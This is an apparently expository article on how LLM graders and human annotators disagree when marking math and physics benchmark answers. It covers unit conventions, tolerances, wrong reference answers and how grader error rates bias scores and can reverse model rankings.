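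The full problem also asks for the electric field and for the electric displacement in each half. At a distance r from the centre, the field is Q/(2π(ε₁ + ε₂)r²) in SI units and 2Q/((ε₁ + ε₂)r²) in Gaussian units. As written, the Gaussian expression is 4π times the SI one, and the displacements differ by the same factor. A physicist who accepted unlabelled Gaussian answers would therefore disagree with the grader on all four reference answers because of a single choice of units.

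The models being tested aren't given these rules. Their instructions require an explanation, the final answers and a confidence score, but don't mention unit systems. When Feng and colleagues audited the problems, they left the wording of the questions unchanged and kept the original reference answer in disputes over conventions. A Gaussian response to the capacitor problem therefore needs a label to get credit, but an SI response doesn't.

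### Units and rounding

Graders and humans can disagree over units in either direction. In *Synthetic Data Generation & Multi-Step RL for Reasoning & Tool Use*, Goldie, Mirhoseini and colleagues (2025) needed a grader for GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems, and checked by hand 100 verdicts from each of three models released in 2024.

| Grader | False-positive rate | False-negative rate |
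|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-27b | 15% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 0% | 10% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 4% | 0% |

Every error involved units. Gemma-2-27b made only false acceptances and GPT-4o only false rejections, which suggests that the two models differed in how strictly they treated units by default, not that they struggled with the arithmetic. If the percentages are shares of all 100 verdicts, Gemma-2-27b would raise a model's score by 15 points and GPT-4o would lower it by 10. Goldie and colleagues report that the graders still ranked models consistently. The team chose Gemini 1.5 Pro for GSM8K and kept the cheaper Gemma-2-27b for most of their factual questions, where a similar check found 4% false positives and 1% false negatives.

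A written rule should prevent most errors of this kind. Under the rule that Feng and colleagues use, an answer without a unit is wrong unless the question specifies the unit, and graders accept equivalent answers in other units. For example, both "5" and "300 minutes" are correct answers to "How many hours does the journey take?", but "5" is a wrong answer to "How long does the journey take?" because the unit is missing.

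One grading rule for numerical answers accepts an answer that is within 1% of the reference or equals it when rounded to the same number of significant figures. The second condition can be much looser than the first. If the reference is 0.3 metres, any answer from 0.25 to just under 0.35 rounds to it, so the rule can accept an answer that is almost 17% off. A human annotator who expected 1% accuracy would reject 0.34, so the grader and the annotator can disagree without either making a calculation error.

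A percentage tolerance is also unsuitable for counting problems. If a system has exactly 250 possible states, an answer of 251 is wrong but only 0.4% off, so the grader would accept it under the 1% rule, although most mathematicians would not. A separate rule requiring counts to match exactly would fix this.

### Conventions that look like mistakes

Some conventions change an answer by the same factor or sign that a careless mistake would. In relativity, with the speed of light set to 1, the square of the four-momentum (energy and momentum combined) for a particle of mass m is m² under one common sign convention and −m² under the other. Without the convention, a grader can't distinguish a correct −m² from a sign error.

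Fourier transforms, which break a function into waves, cause the same difficulty. Textbooks define them in at least three ways, and each gives a different transform of e^(−x²/2):

- √(2π)e^(−k²/2), if the definition has no factor in front of the integral.
- e^(−k²/2), if it has a factor of 1/√(2π).
- √(2π)e^(−2π²k²), if k counts full cycles instead of radians.

A grader or annotator can sometimes tell a convention from a mistake by comparing the measurable quantities that the answers predict. For the spheres discussed earlier, with radii of 1 and 2 centimetres, a Gaussian capacitance of 2 centimetres is the same physical quantity as 2.2 picofarads. The formula with 4π gives the wrong capacitance in both unit systems. The unlabelled Gaussian formula therefore has a correct interpretation, but the grader or annotator must still decide whether a response deserves credit if it leaves that interpretation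 to the reader.

The overall phase of a quantum state never affects a prediction, so for the spin of an electron, (|↑⟩ + |↓⟩)/√2 and −(|↑⟩ + |↓⟩)/√2 describe the same physical state. Feng and colleagues accept both without asking the response to state a convention. A checker that subtracts one from the other doesn't get zero, so it would reject a correct answer. The state (|↑⟩ − |↓⟩)/√2 is different because the minus sign applies to only one term, but a grader that applied the phase rule too loosely would accept it.

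### Approximations

In one problem from the same benchmark, the task is to find the frequency seen by an observer moving at speed v past a light source of frequency f. The reference answer is in the approximation row of the table, where β is v divided by the speed of light, d is the closest distance and x is the distance from the closest point. Qwen3.5-9B identified the exact formula as relativistic, but guessed that the question came from an early textbook chapter and left out the factor 1/√(1 − β²). The problem doesn't limit the speed, so its answer is wrong.

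The missing factor is easy to excuse because its effect is often small. At a tenth of the speed of light, it changes the frequency by half a percent. If the question had asked for a number instead of a formula, the simpler theory's answer would have been within the 1% tolerance at any speed up to about 14% of the speed of light, even though its formula is wrong as a symbolic answer.

Another problem leaves more room for disagreement. It bends a magnetized iron rod of radius R into a ring with a narrow gap of width w, and asks for the magnetic field at the centre of the gap when w is much smaller than R. The reference answer is μ₀M(1 − w/(2R)), where M is the magnetization and μ₀ is a constant. This is itself an approximation, since it keeps only the first correction for the gap. Two other formulas also have a reasonable claim to be correct:

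| Formula | Value for w = R/10, in units of μ₀M |
|---|---|
| μ₀M, with no correction | 1.0000 |
| μ₀M(1 − w/(2R)), the reference | 0.9500 |
| μ₀M(1 − w/√(w² + 4R²)), with the full correction for a long rod | 0.9501 |

The last formula is more accurate than the reference but not algebraically equivalent to it, so a strict grader would reject it. A physicist would probably accept it, and might accept μ₀M as well, since the question allows a small w without saying which terms to keep. Adding "to first order in w/R" to the question would settle both cases.

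A decimal given for an exact number raises a similar problem. The sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … equals π²/6, or about 1.645. A grader that treats π²/6 as a formula will mark 1.645 wrong because the two are not algebraically equivalent, while a grader that treats it as a number will accept 1.645 as well within the tolerance. It isn't always obvious whether an answer is a formula or a number. When Feng and colleagues had two independent passes assign a part label and a type (numeric, symbolic or text) to every answer, the results differed on 62 of 1,126 problems.

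### Long rearrangements and small differences

In a third physics problem, each molecule has two sites that can hold a gas particle, and the task is to find the fraction of molecules with exactly one site filled. The reference answer simplifies to 2x/(1 + x)², where x is a combination of pressure and temperature. This equals ½ sech²(½ ln x), where sech is the hyperbolic secant. Few annotators would see this at a glance, and a tired one could easily reject a response in that form.

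Substituting a number exposes such errors quickly. At x = 3, both formulas give 0.375, but the similar-looking ½ sech²(ln x) gives 0.18, so it is wrong. A single value can miss the error, since all three formulas give 0.5 at x = 1. A written rule doesn't help here, because graders and humans already agree that equivalent formulas are correct.

Rule-based checkers can fail on far simpler pairs. Yosef, Anschel and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Math Reasoning Evaluation*, present failures of symbolic comparison in two popular evaluation frameworks, Lighteval and SimpleRL, and propose an LLM grader instead. One failure, reproduced in ScienceToStartup's summary of the paper, involves I(0)e^(−t/RC) and I(t) = I₀e^(−t/RC). A physicist would recognize both as the current in a circuit with a resistor and a capacitor. According to the summary, the checker failed because of the "I(t) =" in front.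 The notation I(0) could also cause a failure, because a parser that reads it as I times 0 turns the whole formula into zero.

An answer with a lost factor or sign looks like the reference but isn't equal to it. One problem in the physics benchmark asks for the charge on two concentric cylinders with radii a and b. The figure labels the inner radius b, although most textbooks call it a. Qwen3.5-9B followed the usual labelling and wrote ln(b/a) where the reference has ln(a/b). Since ln(b/a) = −ln(a/b), its charges have the wrong sign.

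The grader doesn't see the figure, so it has to rely on the reference answer to catch this error.

### Hedged and partial answers

Hedged answers cause disagreement because the correct answer is often somewhere in the response. In a problem about neutrinos from a beam of decaying particles, the smallest possible momentum is 0.0104 MeV/c. Qwen3.5-9B derived this value, then reported "≈ 0 GeV/c (or 10 keV/c)". An annotator who read the working might give credit. Feng and colleagues count any hedge between alternatives as wrong, so a model can't improve its score by listing several guesses. Even "10 keV/c" alone would fail, because it is 3.8% below the reference value.

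The limited evidence suggests that graders err by being too lenient with hedges. In the synthetic test described earlier, the benchmark's grader made only two mistakes on the target answers. In both, it accepted a hedge even though its prompt included a rule against hedging.

Multi-part problems need rules about where each answer must appear and how much of it is required. If a response gives two correct results under swapped part labels, the rules reject both, though a human would probably notice the swap. The reference answer for the capacitor's electric field is a single entry, E₁ = E₂, and the rules don't directly cover a response that gives only E₁. Feng and colleagues found one such combined entry during their checks and split it into separate entries.

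The order of an answer's components can also cause disagreement. *Evaluating SageMath-Augmented LLM Agents for Computational and Experimental Mathematics* compares multi-component answers one component at a time. If such a comparison matches components by position, it rejects the two roots of an equation when the response lists them in reverse, even though their order doesn't matter.

### Whether graders accept too much or too little

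*SLMJURY* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) tested 16 small LLM graders, with up to 14 billion parameters, on answers from two models. For the three best graders, about 60% to 65% of the errors were false acceptances. Wrong answers are usually the minority, so this share implies that a grader misjudges them at a higher rate than right answers. For example, if 80% of responses were right, a grader that misjudged 10.5% of all responses, about the error rate of the best grader, and made 62% of its errors by false acceptance would accept about a third of the wrong answers but reject only one right answer in 20.

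This is weaker evidence about formulas than it appears. Five of the eight benchmarks were multiple choice, where most of the disagreements above can't arise. The reference verdicts also came from a program rather than people. If the program failed to recognize an equivalent formula and the grader accepted it, the study would count that as a false acceptance.

Such cases could be common. On the MATH dataset, one of the best graders, Qwen3-14B, disagreed with the program on 5.9% of responses. In Huang and colleagues' tests, the checkers that parse LaTeX rejected 5% of correct answers to MATH problems. If the program in *SLMJURY* made mistakes at a similar rate, those mistakes could account for much of the disagreement. Laddha and colleagues acknowledge that the program may misjudge some unusual formats, and attribute the graders' false rejections on MATH to uncommon notation or unusual derivations.

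They also found that reasoning at length about a derivation can make a small grader more lenient. On GSM-Plus, a set of altered grade-school problems, Qwen2.5-3B judged 96.0% of responses correctly when it answered in a single word, but only 85.5% when it reasoned at length. The added errors were concentrated on solutions with partly correct reasoning and a wrong final answer. A capacitor response that derives the full-sphere formula correctly and then adds two full spheres fits this description.

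Instructions can affect whether a grader wrongly accepts or wrongly rejects answers. When Laddha and colleagues told LLaMA-3.1-8B to be lenient and give partial credit, its accuracy fell from 86.8% to 76.6% because it accepted wrong answers with plausible reasoning. When they told Phi-4-mini to be strict and let it reason at length, its accuracy fell from 87.6% to 75.7% because it rejected correct answers. The accuracy of Qwen3-14B, which gave one-word verdicts, varied by less than 0.1 percentage points across six such instructions.

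Agreement also depends on who or what wrote the response. *From Calculation to Adjudication* finds that LLM graders tend to favour stronger models even when those models' answers are wrong, so graders may be more likely to accept a wrong answer if it comes from a strong model. For partial credit, *RealMath-Eval* (2026) reports a mean squared error of about 3.0 on solutions by high-school students and 1.2 on LLM-written solutions to the same problems.

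### Mistakes about mathematics and questions left open

Some of these disagreements come from mistakes that a calculation can expose. Whether two formulas for the fraction of half-filled molecules agree for every x, or whether a logarithm has a sign error, doesn't depend on the annotator's opinion. Other disagreements remain after the algebra is checked, because the question didn't specify the unit system, the precision or the number of terms to keep. Counting these as grader errors understates the grader's ability, and replacing the grader won't remove them.

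Feng and colleagues found both kinds when they reviewed the answers that all five leading models had missed. They removed 75 problems with confirmed defects. The reference answer was wrong in 27 of these, and the question or answer was ambiguous in another 27. The grading was ambiguous in 11 more, six of which involved rounding or unstated approximations and five of which involved equivalent answers that differed in convention, wording or representation. It was therefore unclear what counted as correct in about half of the removed problems.

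Eleven problems are only 1% of the 1,109 that remained before this review, but the review couldn't find every ambiguous problem. A problem might not have come up for review if even one of the five leading models used the reference answer's convention. If each model had picked one of two conventions at random, all five would have differed from the reference answer on only one ambiguous problem in 32. Models trained on similar textbooks probably make similar choices, so the review should have caught a larger share than that.

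Rules about the form of an answer affect many more verdicts. Feng and colleagues classified 173 of Qwen3.5-9B's wrong answers whose errors were clear. In 28 of them (16.2%), the physics was correct but the final answer left out a quantity, gave conflicting results, or was qualitative when the question required a formula. An annotator who is asked "Did the model solve the problem?" could reasonably accept some of these, while one who is asked "Is the final answer correct and complete?" would reject them.

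An adjudicator can separate the two kinds of disagreement by asking whether the question's wording and a calculation are enough to decide the verdict. Suppose a grader and an annotator disagree on 12 of 200 answers. A calculation shows that the grader was wrong on seven, and the other five depend on an unstated convention. Observed agreement is 94%. If the grader and the annotator were right wherever they agreed, the grader made seven mistakes on the 195 answers with a definite verdict, an error rate of 3.6%. A better grader could reduce that rate, but the other five disagreements need a clearer question, such as one that asks for the capacitance in SI units.

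## Errors from weak graders and wrong reference answers

Clear rules settle disputes about units and conventions, but a grader that follows them can still reach the wrong verdict. It may mark two equivalent formulas as different, or it may correctly compare a response with a reference answer that is wrong. It may also grade some models more leniently than others.

### Omni-Judge and stronger models

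*Omni-MATH* (Gao et al., 2024) contains 4,428 olympiad problems and uses GPT-4o as its main grader. To check GPT-4o, graduate and doctoral students labelled 100 responses, and it matched their labels on 98. The team also released a cheaper grader, Omni-Judge, trained on about 17,600 of GPT-4o's verdicts. Omni-Judge agreed with GPT-4o about 91% of the time on problems outside the training set. It matched the human labels on 86 of the 100 responses (Wilson interval 78% to 91%).

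*Benchmarks Saturate When the Model Gets Smarter Than the Judge* (Ballon, Algaba et al., 2026) compared Omni-Judge with GPT-5 mini, a cheaper version of GPT-5. A mathematician first reviewed every problem, edited 647, and set aside 247 that a grader can't mark against a reference answer. Five models answered the other 4,181, and both graders marked all the responses.

| Model | Score from GPT-5 mini | Score from Omni-Judge | Difference |
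|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 89.9% (1st) | 83.4% (3rd) | −6.5 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 86.9% (2nd) | 87.0% (1st) | +0.1 |
| GPT-5 | 84.5% (3rd) | 83.5% (2nd) | −1.1 |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 83.0% (4th) | 77.5% (4th) | −5.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 79.3% (5th) | 74.9% (5th) | −4.4 |

Gemini 3 Pro leads by three points under one grader and ties with GPT-5 for second place under the other. To find out which grader was more accurate, two mathematicians reviewed 100 of the 338 GPT-5 answers on which the graders disagreed. They traced 14 of the disagreements to errors in the dataset. Omni-Judge was wrong in 96.4% of the rest, or 81 of 84 (Wilson interval 90% to 99%). Most of its errors were in judging whether answers were equivalent.

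Some of these equivalences are elementary. In a problem about the height of a cone, Omni-Judge rejected the response (3 + √93)/6, which is the reference answer, 1/2 + √93/6, written over a common denominator.

Other equivalences are harder to check. One reference answer is the sum of min(n + 1 − i, 2i − 1) for i from 1 to n, which GPT-5 simplified to n(n + 1)/3, rounded up to a whole number. For n = 4, the sum is 1 + 3 + 2 + 1 = 7, and 20/3 rounded up is also 7. The general proof splits the sum at the first i where 2i − 1 reaches n + 1 − i. If n = 3m + 1, the terms before that point add up to 1 + 3 + 5 + … = m², and the rest add up to (2m + 1)(m + 1). The total is 3m² + 3m + 1, which is n(n + 1)/3 rounded up, and the other values of n work the same way. Omni-Judge rejected the response because the two formulas had different structures, while GPT-5 mini accepted it. The mathematicians used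 a panel of LLMs to help confirm the equivalence, so a human annotator working quickly could easily have made Omni-Judge's mistake.

Omni-Judge doesn't seem to have become less accurate since 2024. It agreed with GPT-5 mini on 92% of GPT-5's answers, about the same as its earlier agreement with GPT-4o. But the models in the original comparison scored from 14% to 61%. These five are within 11 points of one another, so grading errors of a few points can now change their order.

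The errors also went in both directions. The two graders disagreed on 338 of GPT-5's answers, but their scores differ by only 1.1 points, or about 44 answers. Omni-Judge must therefore have rejected about 190 answers that GPT-5 mini accepted, and accepted about 150 that GPT-5 mini rejected. Given the audit results, most of those 150 were probably false acceptances.

Ballon and colleagues also divided the problems into four groups by difficulty. The table shows Omni-Judge's score minus GPT-5 mini's in each group, in percentage points.

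| Model | Easiest | Second | Third | Hardest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | −3.3 | −4.7 | −8.7 | −12.0 |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | −3.1 | −4.7 | −5.9 | −9.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −2.5 | −3.9 | −5.7 | −6.7 |
| GPT-5 | −2.3 | −2.0 | −1.6 | +2.3 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | −1.5 | −1.4 | +1.1 | +3.9 |

For three models, Omni-Judge's shortfall grew steadily with difficulty. For GPT-5 and Kimi K2 Thinking, Omni-Judge was stricter than the other grader on easy problems and more lenient on the hardest. A fixed correction to Omni-Judge's scores would not restore the right order, because its errors depend on both the problem and the model.

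The audit covered only GPT-5's answers, but the change at the top of the ranking depends mainly on Gemini 3 Pro's. If GPT-5 mini was also right in most disputes over Gemini's answers, as is likely, Gemini deserves first place. Checking a sample of those disputes would settle it. The mathematicians also reviewed only disagreements, so the audit can't show how often both graders gave the same wrong verdict.

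### Why graders defer to the reference answer

GPT-5 mini's instructions, like those of the graders described earlier, are to treat the reference answer as correct, so it can grade problems it can't solve. In 2024, GPT-4o solved only 30.5% of the problems in *Omni-MATH*, so a grader that relied on GPT-4o's own answers instead of the reference answers would have used a wrong one about 70% of the time.

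Deferring to the reference answer harms grading when the reference is wrong. *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* measured this by giving graders false solutions to 1,151 school and textbook questions. DeepSeek-V3.2 created the false solutions by altering each official answer in one of five ways, such as flipping a sign, doubling the main number or changing it by a factor of ten. The table shows the results alongside the error rates from the earlier comparison, all as percentages of the available marks.

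| Grader | No solution | Correct solution | False solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 13.1% | 8.3% | 38.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 12.0% | 6.5% | 24.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 9.2% | 7.0% | 21.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 18.5% | 11.2% | 36.9% |
| Grok 4.1 | 11.2% | 10.1% | 38.4% |

Every grader did much worse with a false reference solution than with none. The researchers conclude that the graders defer to the reference and don't evaluate the physics independently. The first claim is well supported, but the deference was only partial. Human markers gave full marks to 652 of the answers. A grader that always followed the false solution would have given these answers almost no marks, and its error would have been close to 100%. The graders' actual errors on them ranged from about 29% to 60%, so they often gave credit that the false solution didn't support.

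They did this even though the prompt discouraged it. It told them to compare the response with the solution and to be strict, and it required a mark without any written reasoning. A grader allowed to work through the physics and question the solution might have caught more of the false ones, but it might also have rejected more of the correct ones.

### Plausible wrong numbers

The Durham study also looked at individual answers on which all five graders gave the same verdict and the human mark was the opposite.

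| Verdicts | No solution | Correct solution |
|---|---|---|
| Full marks from all five graders, zero from the humans | 13 | 2 |
| Zero from all five graders, full marks from the humans | 9 | 12 |

The 13 answers in the first row were all to one-mark numerical problems, and the responses gave plausible numbers in suitable units. In one problem, a man loses 1,500 kilocalories by evaporating water, and the task is to find the mass of water. The official answer is 2.59 kg, and the response was 2.76 kg. The difference probably comes from the latent heat, the energy needed to evaporate each kilogram. The official answer fits the latent heat at body temperature, while the response fits a value close to the one at boiling point. Because 2.76 kg looks plausible, a grader without the solution would have to notice the choice of latent heat to mark the response wrong.

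In another case, the graders' verdict may have been defensible. The problem asks for the total force on the bottom of a swimming pool that measures 28.0 by 8.5 metres and is 1.8 metres deep. The response gave 4.2 million newtons, the weight of the water. The official answer, 28 million newtons, also includes the force from air pressure above the pool. "Total force" suggests the larger figure, but a physicist could reasonably read the question as being about the water alone.

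Giving the graders the correct solution removed most of these errors because it let them detect that the numbers differed. In one of the two remaining errors, all five graders accepted a force of 5,882 newtons although the solution gave 5,760, about 2% less.

The solution didn't help with answers that the graders had wrongly rejected. Unanimous rejections rose from nine to 12, but that rise is too small to show that solutions make graders stricter. One question asks how much longer a 100-metre field is than a 100-yard field. The official answer is 9.4 yards, and all five graders gave zero to 9.361 yards, which is more precise. Another asks for an estimate of the number of books in a library, and many numbers are acceptable. An official answer doesn't show how far a response may differ from it, so such cases need a stated tolerance.

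When given false solutions, all five graders gave no marks to five answers that the humans had marked fully correct. The questions were worth several marks and included derivations and multi-step calculations. The answers showed correct working, so the graders had evidence that the solutions they were given were wrong.

The error rates give a rough idea of when deference is worthwhile. Averaged over the five graders, the error was 12.8% without a solution, 8.6% with a correct one and 32.0% with a false one. If a share w of a benchmark's reference answers is wrong, a grader that uses them has an expected error of

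8.6(1 − w) + 32.0w

This equals 12.8 when w is 18%. Below that, these graders do better on average with the reference answers than without them. The break-even point varies from about 4% for Grok 4.1, which gained little from correct solutions, to 30% for Claude Opus 4.5. It would probably be higher on harder problems, where graders make more mistakes without a reference answer. The estimate also assumes that real errors in reference answers mislead graders about as much as the artificial ones did.

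### How often reference answers are wrong

Some benchmarks contain enough wrong reference answers to matter. When Feng and colleagues audited *PHYSICS* for its 2026 revision, they corrected at least one reference answer in 245 of the 1,034 problems they released, or 24%. The 1,034 problems have 2,559 answers in total, so they corrected at least 245 answers, or about 10%. In another 264 problems, only the worked solution needed correcting.

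These errors remained after several human checks. Seven physics students who had passed a qualification test prepared the original problems and solutions. A second annotator checked each problem, and the research team reviewed every annotation.

LLM agents running Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra carried out the audit. One agent solved each problem without the reference answer, and the system saved its attempt before revealing the reference. This order matters because an agent that saw the reference first might accept it as readily as the graders did in the Durham experiment. A second agent compared the attempt with the reference. It could correct the reference only if an independent derivation established an error and another agent confirmed it. A further agent with no earlier context then reviewed the results.

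Even a small correction to a reference answer can change a verdict. The reference answer to a problem about the highest voltage a cylindrical capacitor can withstand was 9.2 × 10³ volts, but recalculating it gives 9.1 × 10³. The values differ by 1.1%, just outside the benchmark's 1% tolerance, so the grader would have rejected the correct answer.

A later check shows why a grader shouldn't overrule a reference answer whenever strong models disagree with it. Feng and colleagues looked for problems where two Qwen models gave the same answer but it differed from the reference. They checked 122 such problems by independent derivation and confirmed an error in the reference for only six. The main audit had already removed most of the errors, so the share would have been higher in the original benchmark. Still, two models from the same family can easily make the same mistake, and a grader that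 accepted their answer would have been wrong in most of these cases.

Researchers have also started to revise other benchmarks in this way. *HLE-Verified*, for example, revises Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of 2,500 expert-level questions.

### Perfect agreement on wrong verdicts

While auditing the two graders, Ballon and colleagues incidentally found 11 reference answers that were wrong or incomplete. One problem asks for all pairs of positive integers (m, n) for which mn − 1 divides m² + n². The reference answer lists only (2, 1), (3, 1), (1, 2) and (1, 3). But (9, 2) also works, since 9 × 2 − 1 = 17 and 9² + 2² = 85 = 5 × 17. GPT-5 answered that the solutions are all the pairs with m² + n² = 5(mn − 1), of which there are infinitely many, and the mathematicians confirmed that this is complete.

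GPT-5 mini rejected the response because it included pairs that the reference didn't list. Omni-Judge accepted it because it contained the four reference pairs. That verdict was right, but the reasoning was faulty, because it would also justify accepting a response that added wrong pairs to a complete list.

In the 14 disagreements that involved dataset errors, the mathematicians counted nine wrong verdicts by GPT-5 mini and five by Omni-Judge. The numbers are small, but the pattern is the opposite of that in the other disagreements, where Omni-Judge made nearly all the mistakes. A more capable grader that follows its instructions closely will reproduce the errors in its reference answers more reliably.

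Comparing the grader with human annotators won't reveal errors caused by wrong reference answers if the annotators mark by the same references. Suppose 20 of the 200 responses in a sample answer problems with wrong references. Of these 20, 14 are correct, two repeat the reference's mistake, and four are wrong in some other way. An annotator and a grader who both follow the references reject the 14 correct responses and accept the two that repeat the mistake. If they mark everything else correctly, they agree on all 200 responses and kappa is 1, but 16 of their shared verdicts are wrong.

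Suppose a second grader recognizes the errors in the reference answers and marks all 200 responses correctly. It agrees with the annotator on only 184, or 92%. A research team choosing between the two graders by agreement would pick the first, which makes 16 mistakes.

Annotators could solve a random sample of problems before seeing the reference answers, along with the problems on which several unrelated models reject the reference. Reviewing disagreements between the first grader and the annotator wouldn't help, since the two never disagree.

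A stored answer can also be correct but useless for grading. Of the 247 problems that Ballon and colleagues set aside, 115 require a proof and 54 require an estimate. In one, the solver must prove or disprove that a certain circle exists, and the stored answer is "Proven: such a circle S exists." GPT-5 answered "True" and gave a proof. Omni-Judge rejected the response because the final answer didn't match, and it had no way to assess the proof from the prompt or the stored answer. Other problems refer to a missing figure. When GPT-5 said it needed the figure to find a perimeter, Omni-Judge marked the response wrong, although the problem can't be solved as given.

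### Whether graders favour particular models

The errors described so far depend on the mathematics or the reference answer. A model's writing style could also influence a grader, leading it to grade equally good answers from different models differently.

*From Calculation to Adjudication* tested this in 2024 with pairs of solutions to mathematics problems. The judge received each pair without a reference answer and had to decide whether both, one or neither was correct. Eight models supplied the solutions, giving 36 pairings, including each model paired with itself.

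When exactly one of the two solutions was right, judges did well if it came from the stronger model, and in some pairings Llama 3.1 70B, as a judge, was correct almost every time. If the right solution came from the weaker model, accuracy was low, often below 20%. Judges' accuracy correlated strongly with the gap between the two models' overall scores. The researchers infer that judges are biased towards stronger models, perhaps because they write more convincingly.

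Another possible explanation is that the judge makes the same mistake as the strong model. Problems that a strong model gets wrong and a weak one gets right are unusual, and many may contain a trap that catches capable models. A judge with similar abilities could fall into the same trap and choose the strong model's wrong answer, even if the writing did not influence its choice.

To test the role of style, the researchers trained simple classifiers to predict the judges' verdicts from the words or the grammatical patterns in the solutions. The classifiers were right about 70% to 75% of the time. But words and grammatical patterns can also reflect whether a solution is correct, so this result doesn't separate the effect of style from that of correctness. Having one model rewrite all the solutions in the same style, without changing the mathematics, would separate them better.

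Either way, the effect should be smaller when the grader has a reference answer, because it then compares two formulas instead of deciding which of two arguments is more convincing. The bias could still appear when the comparison is hard. For example, a grader that can't follow a long rearrangement might accept it because the derivation looks competent.

Graders don't always favour writing that resembles their own. In the Durham study's essay task, human markers gave almost the same average mark to essays by people (66.2) and by AI models (66.4), but the LLM graders gave lower marks to the AI-written essays under nearly all conditions. *Omni-MATH* reports a similar result for one pair of related models, GPT-5 mini and GPT-5. As a grader, GPT-5 mini ranked GPT-5 third, while Omni-Judge ranked it second. GPT-5 mini gave GPT-5 a score 1.1 points higher than Omni-Judge did, but it gave Gemini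 3 Pro, a competitor's model, a score 6.5 points higher. Omni-Judge is too inaccurate to serve as a neutral standard, but these results show no sign that GPT-5 mini favoured GPT-5.

The clearest reason to suspect that a model favors its own responses when grading comes from *PHYSICS*, where GLM-5.3-Flash scored its own responses about five points higher than DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scored them. But GLM-5.3-Flash also graded Qwen3.5-9B, an unrelated model, more leniently than DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash did, so general leniency could explain the gap.

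Much of the five-point gap may also come from correct answers. In the blind review, at least 25 of the 29 Qwen answers that only GLM-5.3-Flash accepted were correct. If the same share held for GLM-5.3-Flash's own responses, only about 0.7 of the five points would come from accepting wrong answers. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash is not a neutral grader, since it is scored on the same benchmark and ranks just above GLM-5.3-Flash.

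A fairer test would have both graders mark responses from many models:

favouritism = gap on the grader's own responses − average gap on other models' responses

If GLM-5.3-Flash scored every model's responses five points higher than DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash did, the difference between the increase for its own responses and the increase for other models' responses would be zero. If it scored its own responses five points higher and the others one point higher, the difference would be four points, though its own responses might still deserve the extra credit. Unless the two graders are also compared on the other models, replacing only GLM-5.3-Flash's score with the stricter one would be unfair, because the other models would keep their scores from the more lenient grader. That replacement would move GLM-5.3-Flash from sixth place to eighth among the 53 models.

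A model can also gain an advantage if it helped correct the reference answers. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol helped audit *PHYSICS*, and they rank first and third on the revised benchmark. If an audit agent replaced a correct reference with its own mistake, and the agents reviewing the change made the same mistake, the model would later get credit for repeating it. Requiring independent derivations makes this less likely, but models from one company may share errors. Feng and colleagues could check for this by comparing the rankings on the 245 problems with corrected answers to those on the other 789. If a model led only on the corrected problems, that would be a reason to have physicists check those answers by hand.

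## How grading errors change benchmark scores and how to correct them

A benchmark's published score is the share of responses that the grader accepts, so it depends on the grader's errors as well as the model's ability. Those errors can change a ranking, as they did at the top of *Omni-MATH*. Researchers can estimate and correct the error in a score by comparing the grader with human labels, but the corrected score is less precise and relies on assumptions about the labelled answers.

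### From error rates to an observed score

Let θ be a model's true accuracy, s the grader's sensitivity and c its specificity. The grader accepts a share s of the right responses and a share 1 − c of the wrong ones, so

observed score = θs + (1 − θ)(1 − c)

Suppose s is 0.97 and c is 0.80.

| True accuracy | Right and accepted | Wrong but accepted | Observed score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 87.3% | 2.0% | 89.3% |
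| 30% | 29.1% | 14.0% | 43.1% |

The strong model's score is almost correct, but the weak model's is 13 points too high because many more of its answers are wrong and the grader accepts some of them. Grading errors multiply the gap between the models by Youden's J (s + c − 1, here 0.77), which shrinks it from 60 points to 46.2.

Lee and colleagues show that the observed score is too high when the true accuracy is below (1 − c)/(2 − s − c) and too low when it is above. Here that point is 0.20/0.23, or 87%. At 87%, a model with 1,000 responses has 870 right and 130 wrong. The grader rejects 26 of the right ones and accepts 26 of the wrong ones, so the score is correct even though 52 verdicts are wrong. One in five of the 130 rejected responses is correct, which is a problem for anyone using them to study the model's mistakes.

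### How a ranking can reverse

If the grader has the same error rates for every model, and J is positive, a better model always has a higher expected score. The order can change if the rates differ. Suppose model A solves 80% of the problems and model B solves 78%. Sensitivity is 0.97 for both, but B's wrong answers are more plausible, so specificity is 0.80 for A and only 0.60 for B. The expected scores are

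A: 0.80 × 0.97 + 0.20 × 0.20 = 81.6%

B: 0.78 × 0.97 + 0.22 × 0.40 = 84.5%

B appears to lead by 2.9 points, although A is two points better. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (Crayton, 2026) gives the general rule that each score has a bias of (1 − θ)(1 − c) − θ(1 − s), and that the error in a comparison is the difference between the two biases. Here the biases are +1.6 points for A and +6.5 points for B, which shifts the comparison by 4.9 points in B's favor.

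Crayton measured this effect in a study of how models respond to questions about invented films, cities and scientists. An automatic scorer checked whether each reply made an unsupported claim. Its overall F1, a measure that combines precision and sensitivity, was 0.916, but its false-positive rate ranged from 2.6% to 33.3% across six kinds of prompt. On 300 matched cases, prompts expressing certainty produced 9.3 points more unsupported claims than neutral prompts according to the scorer. Using the reference labels, the difference was only 2.3 points, with an interval that included zero. The reference labels came from another LLM, so the study shows that a scorer's errors can vary by condition, but it doesn't measure how far either set of labels was from human judgement.

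A grader that agrees closely with human annotators can still distort benchmark scores. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, prove that an agreement rate of r allows a bias of up to 1 − r in either direction. At 98% agreement, a weaker model's score could be two points too high and a stronger model's two points too low, which would hide a true gap of four points.

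They also describe a case in which grading errors completely reverse the ranking of models. A grader without reference answers marks yes-or-no questions by comparing the models' answers with its own. Every model correctly answers all the questions the grader gets right, so the models differ only on questions the grader gets wrong. On those questions, the grader marks correct answers wrong and incorrect answers right, so the best model gets the lowest score. Giving the grader correct reference answers prevents this failure.

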